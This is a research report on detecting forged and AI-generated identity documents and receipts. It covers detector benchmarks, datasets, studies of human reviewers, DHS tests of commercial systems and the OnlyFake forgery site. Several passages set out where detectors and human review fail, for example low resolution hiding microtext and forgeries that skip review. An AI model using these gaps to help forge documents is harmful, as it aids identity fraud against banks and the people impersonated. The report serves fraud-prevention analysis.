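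Even that may overstate the benefit of calibration. In the paper's main results, PSCC-Net has an F1 of 0.316 on the same dataset at the default threshold, almost the same as the 0.319 it reached here after calibration on 200 images. On a second dataset, its calibrated score of 0.110 is lower than its default score of 0.134 in the main results. In the third example, FFDN on receipts, the default scores match, and calibration raised F1 from 0.043 to 0.102, which is still poor. For some other detectors, a new threshold lowered the score.

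Resetting the threshold takes little effort and is worth trying, but the table of AUC and F1 shows that it could improve results only slightly on identity cards. Even with the ideal threshold chosen separately for each image, the best F1 on FantasyID is about 0.35.

The researchers calculated this benchmark's scores only on altered images, so the scores measure how well a detector marks an edit on a document that is known to be forged. A bank also needs to know how many honest customers the detector would turn away, which the benchmark does not measure.

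### Face swaps and text edits on identity cards

FantasyID includes untouched cards, so it can answer that question for invented documents. Korshunov and colleagues tested four published detectors on it without retraining them. They chose each threshold on a separate set of images so that 10% of the forgeries there would pass, then applied it to the test cards. In this report's terms, which reverse the paper's labels, the results were:

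| Detector | Text edits accepted | Face swaps accepted | Genuine cards rejected | AUC, text edits | AUC, face swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.1% | 34.7% | 62.0% | 0.995 | 0.558 |
| MMFusion | 0.1% | 28.0% | 47.7% | 0.998 | 0.615 |
| UniFD | 7.4% | 7.3% | 92.7% | 0.543 | 0.484 |
| FatFormer | 1.1% | 24.0% | 92.3% | 0.576 | 0.436 |

TruFor and MMFusion gave almost every text edit a higher suspicion score than almost every genuine card, yet they rejected about half or more of the genuine cards. The threshold had been chosen on other images and was much too strict for these, though a different one would have separated the two groups well. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem for pixels, and here it affects whole cards.

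No threshold would have helped much on face swaps. TruFor and MMFusion depend heavily on the boundary between edited and original areas, which the face-swapping software blurred. The text edits were closer to a plain cut and paste. UniFD and FatFormer failed on both kinds of edit. They are built to detect wholly artificial images, and they shrink each card to 224 by 224 pixels, which erases most of the evidence around small text.

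The text results could give a bank too much confidence, because simple cut-and-paste edits are the easiest for these detectors to catch. The DeepID Challenge, held in 2025, included harder ones. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams trained their detectors on FantasyID, and how the challenge then tested them on familiar attacks, unfamiliar attacks and documents from a different source. According to Das and colleagues, 26 teams took part, and the other source was a private set of 20,000 real identity documents.

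The successful teams mostly built on existing detectors. The team with the best results on the real documents adapted TruFor. *EdgeDoc* (2025) describes the entry that took third place in the challenge, a small network that combines the visible image with a noise fingerprint like TruFor's. Training on identity cards clearly helped with the attacks in FantasyID.

It did not help with small text edits that the organizers had blended smoothly into the background. Changing a digit in a birth year is an edit of this kind. On these edits, every team had a Matthews correlation coefficient near zero. This measure compares the pixels a detector marks with the ones that changed, and it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. It only measures whether a detector located the edit, so a detector could in principle have suspected the card without locating the change.

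Das and colleagues also write that TruFor and MMFusion were nearly random on face swaps in this setting, with average error rates of 37 to 58%, where 50% is chance. Those figures match the earlier FantasyID test, but the 58% there was FatFormer's average, while TruFor's was 48% and MMFusion's was 38%. MMFusion therefore looks slightly better than random, but not by enough to be useful.

### Checking one field at a time

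A detector that examines each field separately doesn't have to shrink the whole card. FLiD, the field-cropping detector in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, resizes each crop to a standard size. A pretrained network, left unchanged, converts each crop into 576 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to estimate whether the field is genuine. The card's score is the lowest score of any field, so high scores on genuine fields can't offset a low score on a forged date.

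| What the forger changed | AUC | EER | Genuine cards rejected when 10% of forgeries pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.834 | 24.7% | 43.0% |
| Text | 0.926 | 18.5% | 27.0% |
| Both | 0.837 | 23.2% | 46.9% |

A comparison model given the whole card scored close to chance on all three. FLiD also takes little compute to run, with 191,000 trainable parameters.

Cards with two kinds of forgery were harder to catch than cards with forged text alone, even though they give the detector more chances to notice something. The lowest-score rule probably explains part of this, because it also gives a genuine card more chances to fail. If five field checks each wrongly flagged 5% of genuine fields, independently of one another, the system would flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of genuine cards.

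Accurate cropping made a large difference. The AUC for text edits was 0.998 with hand-drawn boxes, 0.926 with automatic boxes, and 0.72 with one loose box around all the text. A service that already crops fields for its extraction model could reuse those crops if they are tight and come from the full-resolution image.

The paper reports that FLiD was more accurate than TruFor, by 4.7 percentage points on text and 10.7 on faces, but doesn't compare their AUC. In the FantasyID study, TruFor's AUC for text edits was above 0.99, higher than FLiD's, although the two studies divided the images differently. FLiD's advantage on text may therefore come from a better threshold. Its advantage on faces is large enough to be real, but FLiD had trained on other FantasyID cards and TruFor had not. All of FLiD's results come from that dataset, so they don't show whether it recognizes a forged field or only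 the marks left by a few editing programs.

### Documents that AI has generated or edited

Zhao and colleagues write that all eight of their datasets predate editing with generative AI. This is true of most of them, but FantasyID's text edits come from generative models. Newer image generators can redraw a field along with the paper texture behind it, leaving no pasted patch with a clear outline.

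Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested whether detectors of AI-generated images can fill this gap. Their first test used 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other things, plus an artificial version of each made by the same generators with the same settings. For six detectors, AUC was about seven points lower on documents than on other photographs. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the real images. At that setting, DDA, the detector that did best on ordinary photographs, caught 73% of the fakes there and 59% of the fake documents.

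The main reason seems to be that documents have large plain areas with little evidence. Many detectors examine only a crop from the centre of the image. When Fu and colleagues tried 25 crops from each image, the most suspicious crop often scored far above the central one, and the difference was greater for documents. Crops with dense text were the most informative. DDA caught 45% of fakes from crops without text and 63% from crops full of text.

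Dense text also changed the scores. To accept 95% of real crops, a detector called B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 for crops with no text and 0.21 for crops with a lot of text. With one fixed threshold, text-rich crops look harder to classify, and an earlier study had concluded that they were. An identity card contains a portrait, a patterned background and a few short lines of text, so a single threshold could easily suit one part and not another.

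The researchers then assembled a larger test, AIGDoc, with 27,000 artificial images in 17 groups. It covers receipts, invoices, newspapers, exam papers and similar material, but no identity cards. Each group has as many real images as artificial ones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of nine published detectors | 70.2% |
| The researchers' detector, central crop | 69.5% |
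| The same design, crop with the densest text | 79.1% |
| The same, trained on documents | 85.3% |

The averages combine very different results for different generators. On images from one commercial editor, the best published detector reached 55% accuracy and the version trained on documents only 61%. On images from another, the published detectors did just as badly, but training on documents raised accuracy to 94%. A firm that tested a document-trained detector only on images from the second editor would overestimate how well it detects forgeries made with the first.

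Some of the worst results were on documents that had never been photographed, such as electronic invoices. One detector, SICA, was right only 8% of the time on edited versions of these. Since guessing would give 50%, SICA must have detected a strong difference between the real and edited files but classified them the wrong way round. Fu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on camera images do not generalise to digital documents. An ID service that accepts both phone photographs and PDF files could have the same problem.

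### Competitions with photographed cards

Presentation attacks have a longer record of independent testing. The PAD-ID-Card competitions are useful because the organizers hold back the test images, so nobody can tune a detector to them. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025) describes test data from real operations. One track gave every team the same synthetic cards for training.

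The first competition recorded an equal error rate (EER) of 21.87% on unfamiliar data, according to Das and colleagues. In 2025, the winner of the track with shared synthetic training data had an EER of 11.34%, Biometric Update reported. The identity-verification company Incode won the other track with 6.36% and was the only team in that track to beat the organizers' baseline. Das and colleagues attribute the better results to large private collections of training images. This is probably right, but the teams also used different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

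The organizers rank teams by a stricter measure than EER:

AVRank = 0.2 × BPCER₁₀ + 0.3 × BPCER₂₀ + 0.5 × BPCER₁₀₀

The three terms are the shares of genuine cards that a detector rejects when it lets through 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks. The strictest setting, 1%, has half of the weight. The winner with the 11.34% EER had an AVRank of 40.48%, and Incode's AVRank was 14.76%.

Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2026) report in *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* that Incode also won the next competition's track based on synthetic data, with an AVRank of 27.82%, well below the 40.48% of the year before. But this competition has a wider scope, including passports, so the two figures may not measure progress on the same task.

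### Learning a new country from a few cards

Detectors trained from scratch need many examples, but few researchers can obtain real identity cards. Some researchers avoid training from scratch by starting from a foundation model, a large model that has already learned general features from a huge number of ordinary images. Das and colleagues review several attempts to do this with DINOv2, a foundation model that Meta trained without human labels.

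Among the best of these results, DINOv2 reached an equal error rate (EER) of 4.33% in one test without any training on forged cards. On IDNet, a large synthetic dataset, adding DINOv2's score to a conventional network's cut the EER from 27.86% to 8.25%. The researchers also found that better images of genuine cards improved performance on new data more than a larger number of attacks did.

Few-shot methods learn a new country's card from a handful of examples. Most use a prototypical network, which converts each example into a list of numbers and averages the lists separately for genuine cards and attacks. A new card is assigned to whichever average is closer. One study used as few as five people's cards per country, but all the cards were synthetic. Another used real cards from Chile, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. With 50 people's cards from a new country, its average equal error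 rate was 3.10%, and the detector rejected 2.80% of genuine cards when it let through 5% of attacks.

These are among the most encouraging figures for a firm that serves many countries, but they cover only colour prints and screens. In that study, prints were easier to detect than screens, the reverse of what Villanueva and colleagues found with small vision-language models. Nobody has yet shown that a few examples are enough to detect injected files.

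### Forgeries that resemble one another

In a study that Das and colleagues summarize, researchers compared identity cards with one another, whereas a detector normally judges each card separately. They adapted DINOv2 using only US cards, then applied it to 20,448 Canadian ones. The model placed similar cards close together, and the researchers looked for suspicious clusters, because cards made by the same people with the same equipment tend to share small defects even if each card would pass on its own.

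The search found 276 cases of fraud. The existing detectors had missed 222 of them, about one in every hundred cards. The detectors' miss rate for all fraud may not be 80%, because the 276 cases are only the ones that clustering found, and nobody knows how many isolated forgeries remained among the other cards.

As a first check, clustering will probably miss the first card from a new source because it needs several similar forgeries to form a group. It is better suited to searching past applications, where a firm can still close an account it opened by mistake.

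### Five detectors on unfamiliar cards

The test by Das and colleagues with 140 printed forgeries included five detectors besides the vision-language models. None had seen the cards before.

| Detector | Training data | APCER | BPCER | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Prints and screens | 27.1% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| AS-DPAD | Prints and screens | 27.9% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| EdgeDoc | FantasyID | 30.7% | 76.5% | 47.1% |
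| Sunlight | Altered photographs, then identity cards | 25.0% | 61.8% | 50.7% |
| Two-Branch | Prints and screens | 32.1% | 82.4% | 52.1% |

Three of the five detectors did about as well as random guessing. At a threshold strict enough to stop 99% of the forgeries, every one of them rejected at least 79% of the genuine cards.

The test was a poor match for EdgeDoc and Sunlight, both entries in the DeepID Challenge. They are designed to detect changes made to an image after capture, but here the researchers edited the design first, then printed and photographed it. The other three detectors had at least been trained on photographed copies. DINOv2's EER of 29.4% is nearly seven times its best result elsewhere, so using a strong foundation model doesn't guarantee that a detector will perform well.

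The detectors' main fault was that they tended to rate real documents as likely forgeries. Two-Branch gave the genuine cards an average 0.28 probability of being genuine, and EdgeDoc and Sunlight gave them about 0.34. The likely cause is that none of the listed identity-card datasets contained a real card. The sample of genuine documents was small, perhaps 34, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an error this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

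### Public datasets without real documents

Privacy law makes it hard to publish pictures of people's identity cards, and many countries forbid tampering with official documents even for research. Researchers therefore make their own. Das and colleagues examined nine public datasets or families of datasets from 2019 to 2025, and these seven show the range:

| Dataset | What it treats as genuine | Forgeries |
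|---|---|---|
| MIDV family | Laminated paper mock-ups | Prints and imitation holograms |
| DLC2021 | Laminated paper mock-ups | Prints and screens |
| KID34K | Plastic cards with invented identities | Prints and screens |
| SIDTD | Templates based on MIDV | Copied and repainted areas, some photographed again |
| IDNet | AI-generated templates | Morphed faces, rewritten text and composites |
| FantasyID | Plastic cards of invented countries | Face swaps and AI-made text edits |
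| FakeIDet-db | Small patches of real Spanish cards | Prints and screens |

Only FakeIDet-db contains anything from real documents. Its data comes from 30 people and shows separate patches, so a detector can't use it to learn the layout of a card or to compare one field with another. No dataset in the audit covers all three of photographed copies, digital edits and wholly AI-generated documents.

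The number of images in a dataset can also be misleading. KID34K has 34,662 images, but Korshunov and colleagues point out that they show only 82 cards. A detector could become very good at recognizing those cards without learning much about forgery. Versions of the same dataset can also differ, so results from different studies don't necessarily come from the same test. The copy of FantasyID that Zhao and colleagues downloaded has about twice as many test images as the original paper describes.

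Most of these datasets are limited because they don't mark which area of a forged card has changed. Das and colleagues say none of them do, but the DeepID Challenge used FantasyID to score teams on identifying the changed area.

### How the data can raise or lower a score

A test becomes too easy when genuine and forged documents differ in something besides the forgery. If every genuine card is a high-quality scan and every forgery is a phone photograph, a detector can get a perfect score by telling scans from photographs. File formats can have the same effect, so Fu and colleagues saved all the generated images in their controlled comparison as JPEGs of the same quality. Using the same card designs or editing software for training and testing is a subtler version of the problem, and probably explains much of the drop from 0.914 to 0.045 for the detector trained on DocTamper.

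Detectors also score higher when the test forgeries are simple. In one study that Das and colleagues cite, a version of DINOv2 trained on patches of real Spanish cards made no errors on DLC2021, whose forgeries are basic prints and screen images of mock-ups. Detectors trained partly on DLC2021 did badly on real cards when Das and colleagues tested them for their survey.

Other flaws make detectors look worse than they are. The MIDV datasets were made from official specimens, with the word "specimen" digitally removed before printing. Later datasets reuse those images as genuine documents. Suppose a detector flags 90% of edited images. If every supposedly genuine card also contains an old edit that is still detectable, the detector may flag 90% of those too and appear no better than chance. A detector trained on such data could learn to ignore editing traces, because they occur in both groups.

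Mock-ups also lower scores because they lack the real holograms, special inks and raised print that some detectors check for. A commercial service that asks the customer to tilt the card under a light might do much better than public tests suggest. It might also do worse, since real cards are scratched, faded and more varied than anything in the table. The competitions with held-back operational images are a better guide than any of the public datasets, but outsiders can't inspect those images or find out why a detector failed on them.

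Microblink's *FREUID Challenge*, a newer collection, tries to cover more kinds of attack by combining physical forgeries with edits by generative AI. It concentrates on types of document that earlier datasets neglect, according to Microblink, which sells software for scanning identity documents. The physical forgeries start from printed documents, so even this collection may not show how a detector handles a worn card from somebody's wallet.

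## How good AI-made forgeries are, and how well people spot them

Automatic detectors often fail on unfamiliar cards, so a firm's safety partly depends on how convincing AI-made forgeries are and whether an employee would notice one. Researchers disagree about how convincing the forgeries are. A few experiments have tested how well people spot forgeries, but none used identity cards.

### What image generators get wrong

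In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) argues that generators copy the look of a document but not its physical make-up. He used publicly available generators, most of them current in 2025, to create document images from descriptions, place flat document images in ordinary scenes, replace portraits and add text. He inspected the results as a document examiner would.

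Images created from a description often showed unnaturally clean cards with letter-like shapes that spelled nothing. Some models added a bear to a driver's licence because the description mentioned California. When the models edited an existing image, they smoothed out fine security patterns and distorted microtext, which is print so small that it looks like a line to the naked eye. They did this even in areas that Vinogradov had told them to leave alone. Their imitations of laser-engraved portraits looked like grey digital photographs.

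Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries good enough to satisfy an expert. His evidence is one examiner's opinion of selected examples, all of which the examiner knew were machine-made. He didn't mix in genuine documents or count successes and failures. Some of the models, such as Stable Diffusion 2, were already old. He set out to ask whether such forgeries could get past human or automated checks, but didn't submit them to either. The study is good evidence that an expert could find traces left by these generators, but only weak evidence that a bank would.

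Das and colleagues take the threat more seriously. They cite a 2025 public demonstration in Bengaluru that produced highly realistic copies of two Indian cards, Aadhaar and PAN. They are particularly concerned about plain plastic cards without holograms or special inks. Even genuine cards of this kind lack much of what Vinogradov looks for.

Das and colleagues also ran their own test, in which generators edited 200 text fields on card images. The characters were correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. If the fields were split equally among the three scripts, only about eight Chinese and four Bengali fields were correct. The researchers don't name the generators, so readers can't tell how advanced the generators were.

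The test measured only whether the characters were right, so the 98% is not the share of English forgeries that would pass a check. A correctly spelled name can still be in the wrong font or on a smudged background. The low accuracy for Chinese and Bengali is less of a barrier to changing a date, because many cards print dates in the same digits whatever script the name is in.

### Newer generators

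The figure for Chinese is probably out of date for some generators. *UltraText Bench* (2026) measured how accurately generators rendered requested text, and found that some did better in English and others in Chinese. At one level of the test, GPT Image 1.5 scored 77 in English and 18 in Chinese, while an open model scored 58 in English and 83 in Chinese. *WeGenBench* (2026) found that scores also varied for pictures that mix the two languages, with two generators scoring 0.82 and 0.80 and a third scoring 0.41. *LoGAN* (2026) reports that Google's Nano-Banana Pro is much better than its predecessor at rendering text in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and other languages.

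These benchmarks cover pictures with text in general. On an identity card, new text also has to match the font, size and background of the text around it. *IDSPACE* (2026) compared two OpenAI models on this harder task. GPT-4o failed to preserve the card's structure. GPT-Image-1 did clearly better and changed all the personal details as asked, but both models got the font size and style wrong. The paper presents a rival document generator, so its authors had a reason to stress these faults. OpenAI has since released two newer image models.

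No published test seems to examine how well the image generators of late 2026 forge identity cards. General results suggest they would do better than the generators Vinogradov examined. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-Image-2 produces cleaner textures and fewer of the small faults that automatic detectors rely on. But nobody has shown that a current generator can reproduce microtext or an engraved portrait well enough to satisfy an expert.

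### Why both views can be right

An extraction model may read a forgery perfectly even if an expert would reject it. When a card is shrunk to 512 pixels wide, as in the low-resolution GPT-4o test, its digits remain readable, but a line of microtext 0.2 mm high is only about one pixel tall. Genuine microtext would also look like a grey line at that size, so the forger's failure to reproduce it isn't visible. The image would have to be about 4,300 pixels wide and in perfect focus for the microtext to be ten pixels tall.

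Vinogradov acknowledges that low resolution, blur, compression and poor light hide the details he relies on, and that some services seem to check little beyond a document's general appearance. He also suspects that commercial forgery services use generators only for supporting tasks, so the limits of fully AI-generated cards may not matter much to them.

He thinks some of the alarm about AI forgeries arises because most people lack the expertise to tell a genuine document from a good fake. But many of the employees who review documents may lack it too, which would help forgers.

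An image generator can print text clearly and still get the wording wrong. In *UltraText Bench*, the model Z-Image-Turbo scored 74 for clarity but only 41 for fidelity to the requested text. An extraction model would probably read clear text with high confidence even if the wording was wrong. Malformed characters, however, may well lower the confidence score, which makes them one of the few faults in AI-made forgeries that could send a card to a human reviewer for the right reason.

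### Three studies of people

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) hired three people with lending experience to review financial documents. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 online workers to rate how realistic receipts looked. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) showed 136 members of the public the kinds of photographs people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts.

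| Study | Material | Forgeries noticed | Genuine items wrongly suspected | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 132 edited PDF files | 10.6% | No genuine files in the test | Not asked |
| Zhang and colleagues | 935 AI-generated and 300 real receipts | 77.0% | 12.0% | Not asked |
| Tan and colleagues | 20 photographs per person, half AI-generated | 65.4% | 35.8% | 5.2 out of 7 |

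Overall accuracy was 79.7% for the receipts and 64.8% for the photographs. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. Ren and colleagues required a written concern that matched a real edit. Zhang and colleagues counted a realism score of 3 or less out of 5 as a vote for "AI-generated", and never asked whether a receipt was fake. If they had also counted a score of 4, the workers would have caught 93% of the AI-generated receipts and wrongly suspected 31% of the real ones.

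Scam.ai employs the researchers behind the loan study and the corresponding author of the receipt study. The company sells software for detecting forged documents, so it benefits if people turn out to be poor at spotting them.

### What the loan reviewers noticed

An AI agent replaced the name, address and identifying numbers on real bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, but left the amounts and dates unchanged. Each loan reviewer received 42 to 47 of these files for one invented applicant and was not told that they had been altered. The reviewers marked 115 of the 132 files as clear.

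They raised concerns about the other 17, and in 14 of those cases at least one concern matched an edit. All 14 involved inconsistent numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. The editing software had introduced these contradictions by mistake, and the researchers knowingly left them in.

| Contradictions in the file | Files judged | Reviewer raised a valid concern |
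|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only with the applicant's other files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer identified an edit by its appearance. They complained that transactions looked cropped and backgrounds looked uneven in seven savings statements, but the genuine statements look the same. The software rewrote the text inside each PDF in the bank's own fonts, so there was probably no cut edge or break in the image noise to see. Editing a photograph of a card requires redrawing pixels, which is more likely to leave a trace.

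The 10.6% is a rough figure because it comes from only three people and several files repeated the same contradiction. One reviewer changed 18 verdicts from suspicious to clear after reporting a labelling mistake, and the study uses the corrected verdicts. Without the correction, the reviewers would have called 33 files suspicious instead of 15, though not necessarily for valid reasons. If they kept to the advertised one to three hours, they also worked fast, at one to four minutes per file.

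The receipt study also found that arithmetic errors gave away many of the fakes. GPT-4o's image generator had drawn numbers without calculating them, so prices often didn't add up to the subtotal. A Claude Sonnet model caught 97% of the AI-generated receipts and reported wrong sums in nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't see such errors. But they asked people to judge only the appearance, and asked the models to check the arithmetic. The typical human rating also took only 14 seconds. People with time and a calculator might have done much better.

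The workers could at least see that something was wrong with these receipts, giving the AI-generated ones an average of 2.60 out of 5 for realism and the real ones 4.47. Newer generators seem to have narrowed this gap. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a later study of more than 3,000 receipts and forms edited with GPT-Image-2, in which people correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. According to Ren and colleagues, the study compared forgeries with their originals, so with a score this close to 50%, people were probably guessing.

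### Suspicion of genuine papers

By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that people wrongly called 51.3% of real receipts and lists synthetic, the worst rate for any of the ten categories, but missed only 29.1% of the synthetic ones.

The reasons people gave for rejecting real receipts explain part of this. They pointed to creases that didn't join up, warped edges or badly aligned text, which are ordinary faults in thin printed paper after a day in somebody's pocket. Telling people to look harder for odd text would not have helped, because they were already doing so.

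Suppose a firm receives 10,000 receipts, of which 100 are fake, and its staff make errors at these rates. They would flag 71 of the fakes and about 5,080 real receipts. Fakes would then make up 1.4% of the flagged receipts, only slightly more than their 1% share of all receipts. The firm's staff would probably be less suspicious than the people in the experiment, who knew that some images might be AI-generated.

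That warning may also help explain why the workers in the receipt study wrongly suspected only 12% of real receipts. Those workers also saw the images at full resolution, while Tan and colleagues displayed theirs 280 to 450 pixels high, with zooming disabled, to imitate the websites where people often judge such evidence. This may have made the task harder than it would be for a reviewer with a good screen.

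How often people caught a fake depended more on the generator than on the category. They caught 93% of the images from the weakest generator and 48.5% of those from the strongest, which is no better than guessing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) similarly reports that 165 people were right 54% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult pictures, including portraits. These results are relevant to cards that show an invented face, but a forger who wants to pass the face comparison usually needs a picture of a real person.

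### Confidence and accuracy

People in the photograph study were more often right when they felt more confident. Their accuracy was about 30% when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7, and 82% when they rated it 7. A firm could therefore get a second opinion on cases where the reviewer is unsure.

Participants were still too confident overall. Tan and colleagues treat a rating of 1 as a 50% chance of being right and a rating of 7 as certainty. On that scale, the average rating of 5.18 means about 85%, but people were right only 65% of the time. The fastest fifth of the answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't decide about. Accuracy stayed the same from the first five images to the last five, but participants got no feedback on their answers.

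Professional experience may not correct this overconfidence, because people rarely find out about the fakes they accept. In ICAEW's *Expenses fraud*, an article from a professional body for accountants, one practitioner says, "I've yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." That may be true, but the practitioner would remember any receipt that had succeeded as a real one.

Tan and colleagues gave the same photographs to four vision-language models. The models never called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the strongest generator. All four were less accurate when they stated higher confidence. People were often right about images that most of the models got wrong, and the reverse also happened. Using both should therefore catch more fakes than using either alone, although both groups were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

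### What carries over to identity cards

The rates in these studies don't carry over to identity cards. Receipts come in thousands of designs, so nobody knows exactly what a given shop's receipt should look like. A country has only a few identity card designs, and a reviewer can learn them or compare an upload with a reference picture. Someone who checks the same card a hundred times a day may notice a wrong font that a member of the public would miss. None of these studies tested such reviewers.

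Cards also contain fewer contradictions than receipts do, and an applicant usually sends one card instead of 40 files. So the best comparison is with contradictions inside a single file, which the loan reviewers reported in 39% of cases. On a passport, the equivalent is a mismatch between the ordinary print and the machine-readable zone, which software can check more reliably than a person can.

The difficulty with worn originals probably does apply to identity documents. Real cards have scratches, faded print and glare, which a reviewer who expects forgeries may mistake for signs of tampering. Reviewers are likely to be overconfident too, since overconfidence isn't specific to receipts. The loan study adds a reason to doubt that experience with documents is enough to spot forgeries, although it included only three people, too few to establish that.

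### What human review adds

For the review of low-confidence fields to stop a forgery, the card has to reach an employee, and the employee has to recognize it:

share of forgeries stopped = share sent to review × share that reviewers recognize

In the earlier invented example, 100 of the 10,000 uploads were forged, and 5, 10 or 55 of those went to review, depending on how easy the forgeries were to read. The table combines these figures with the recognition rates from the loan and receipt studies.

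| Forgeries sent to review | Stopped if reviewers recognize 10.6% | Stopped if they recognize 77% | Stopped if they recognize all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 (hard to read) | 6 | 42 | 55 |
| 10 of 100 (as legible as genuine cards) | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 of 100 (easier to read than genuine cards) | About 1 in two batches | 4 | 5 |

Even perfect reviewers would stop only 5 or 10 forgeries out of 100 if the rest never reached them. To stop more, the firm would have to select cards for review by some sign of forgery instead of by how hard they are to read.

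The recognition rate depends on which cards reach the reviewer, but the formula uses the same rate for every card. Crude forgeries with smudged or crooked text are more likely to score low and are also easier to recognize, which would make review more useful than the table shows. But low scores often come from blur and bad light, which also hide microtext and the edges of an edit. Reviewers would then see the images with the least evidence, while sharp images, where a close look might reveal signs of forgery, would go through automatically.

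The loan reviewers had instructions to look for authenticity problems and still found few, so an employee who only compares extracted fields with the picture will probably find even fewer.

A firm could learn more by sending trained examiners a random sample of the cards its model read with high confidence, along with the original full-size images. If 1% of those cards were forged, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten forgeries. That would give the firm a rough idea of what the automatic route lets through, provided the examiners can recognize the forgeries.

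## Forged documents in real identity checks

Government tests give the best evidence of how commercial identity checks handle forged documents, because the testers know which documents are fake. A court case and a journalist's experiment show that a forgery can pass a real check, but not how often one does. Reports from banks are weaker evidence because banks can report only the forgeries they eventually notice, and statistics from companies that sell identity checks are weaker still.

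### Government tests of commercial systems

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial document checks in two programmes at its Maryland Test Facility. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the first, in which 12 systems judged 1,000 genuine state-issued ID cards and 1,000 fakes using only ordinary photographs from several kinds of smartphone. Before the test, Federal News Network quoted DHS's Arun Vemury asking how well anyone could tell from such a photograph whether a driver's licence was real.

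DHS did not publish the detailed results, but it reported that accuracy varied with the state that issued the card and the phone used to photograph it. It also recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and the NIST limit mentioned earlier comes from that recommendation.

The second programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), produced published error rates for seven systems, though DHS withheld the vendors' names. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how DHS used genuine and counterfeit IDs and smartphone images, and measured the error rates independently. DHS calls them document false accept and false reject rates. They closely match APCER and BPCER under the definitions in the FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026).

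For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal. Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one system met both thresholds. Two vendors later identified themselves, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their exact figures. As in earlier examples, the last column below assumes that 1% of uploads are forged.

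| System | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Forged share of accepted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 0.01% |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| Unnamed system 4 | over 10% | over 97% | over 3% |

Microblink's result is far better than most of the academic tests would suggest. When researchers held GPT-5 to a similar rate of accepting forgeries, it rejected 78% of genuine documents. The two tests used different documents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good commercial product can do much better than a general-purpose model.

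The unnamed system in the last row accepted forged documents more often than genuine ones. The share of forgeries among its approvals would therefore be more than three times their share among uploads, a worse result than approving applicants at random.

Incode's system rejected hardly any genuine documents, so a stricter setting might have met both thresholds. If so, its high rate of accepted forgeries is partly the result of a choice to turn away few honest customers.

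Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) says that the test covered more than 2,000 documents from 24 states and that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Microblink sells the product that had the best result, so it benefits from the comparison. Biometric Update mentions cards from only two states, Maryland and California, and says that a DHS investigations laboratory supplied the fakes.

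These results are limited evidence about forged files that an applicant uploads directly, because the published descriptions concern documents that testers photographed with phones. They also cover only the document check. Looking up names in official records might catch some of the forgeries these systems accepted, while careless reviewers at a bank might undo some of the check's benefit.

Both programmes tested face comparison separately. In the first, 55% of the errors arose when software extracted portrait data from the document image, before it compared faces. Impostors of the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often as random ones, which matters when someone borrows a genuine passport. In the second, 10 of 16 systems met all the thresholds. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some systems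 had trouble as early as cropping the portrait from the card. These extraction failures involve the portrait, so they aren't evidence that the software misread a name or a date.

In September 2026, DHS extended its RIVR testing to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). DHS is taking applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and plans to share deepfake data. It does not seem to have published results from this round yet.

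The extension is useful because success against physical counterfeits doesn't guarantee success against generated images. But the new results will be hard to interpret unless DHS separates forgeries that testers show to a camera from those they inject digitally.

### The OnlyFake case

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of identity documents for use in online checks that accept a scan or a photograph. The best account of what it sold is *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Its products included driver's licences for all 50 US states, US passports and passport cards, Social Security cards, and passports of about 56 other countries. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could buy packages of up to 1,000 images. Prosecutors say the site produced at least about 10,000 documents between roughly 2021 and 2024.

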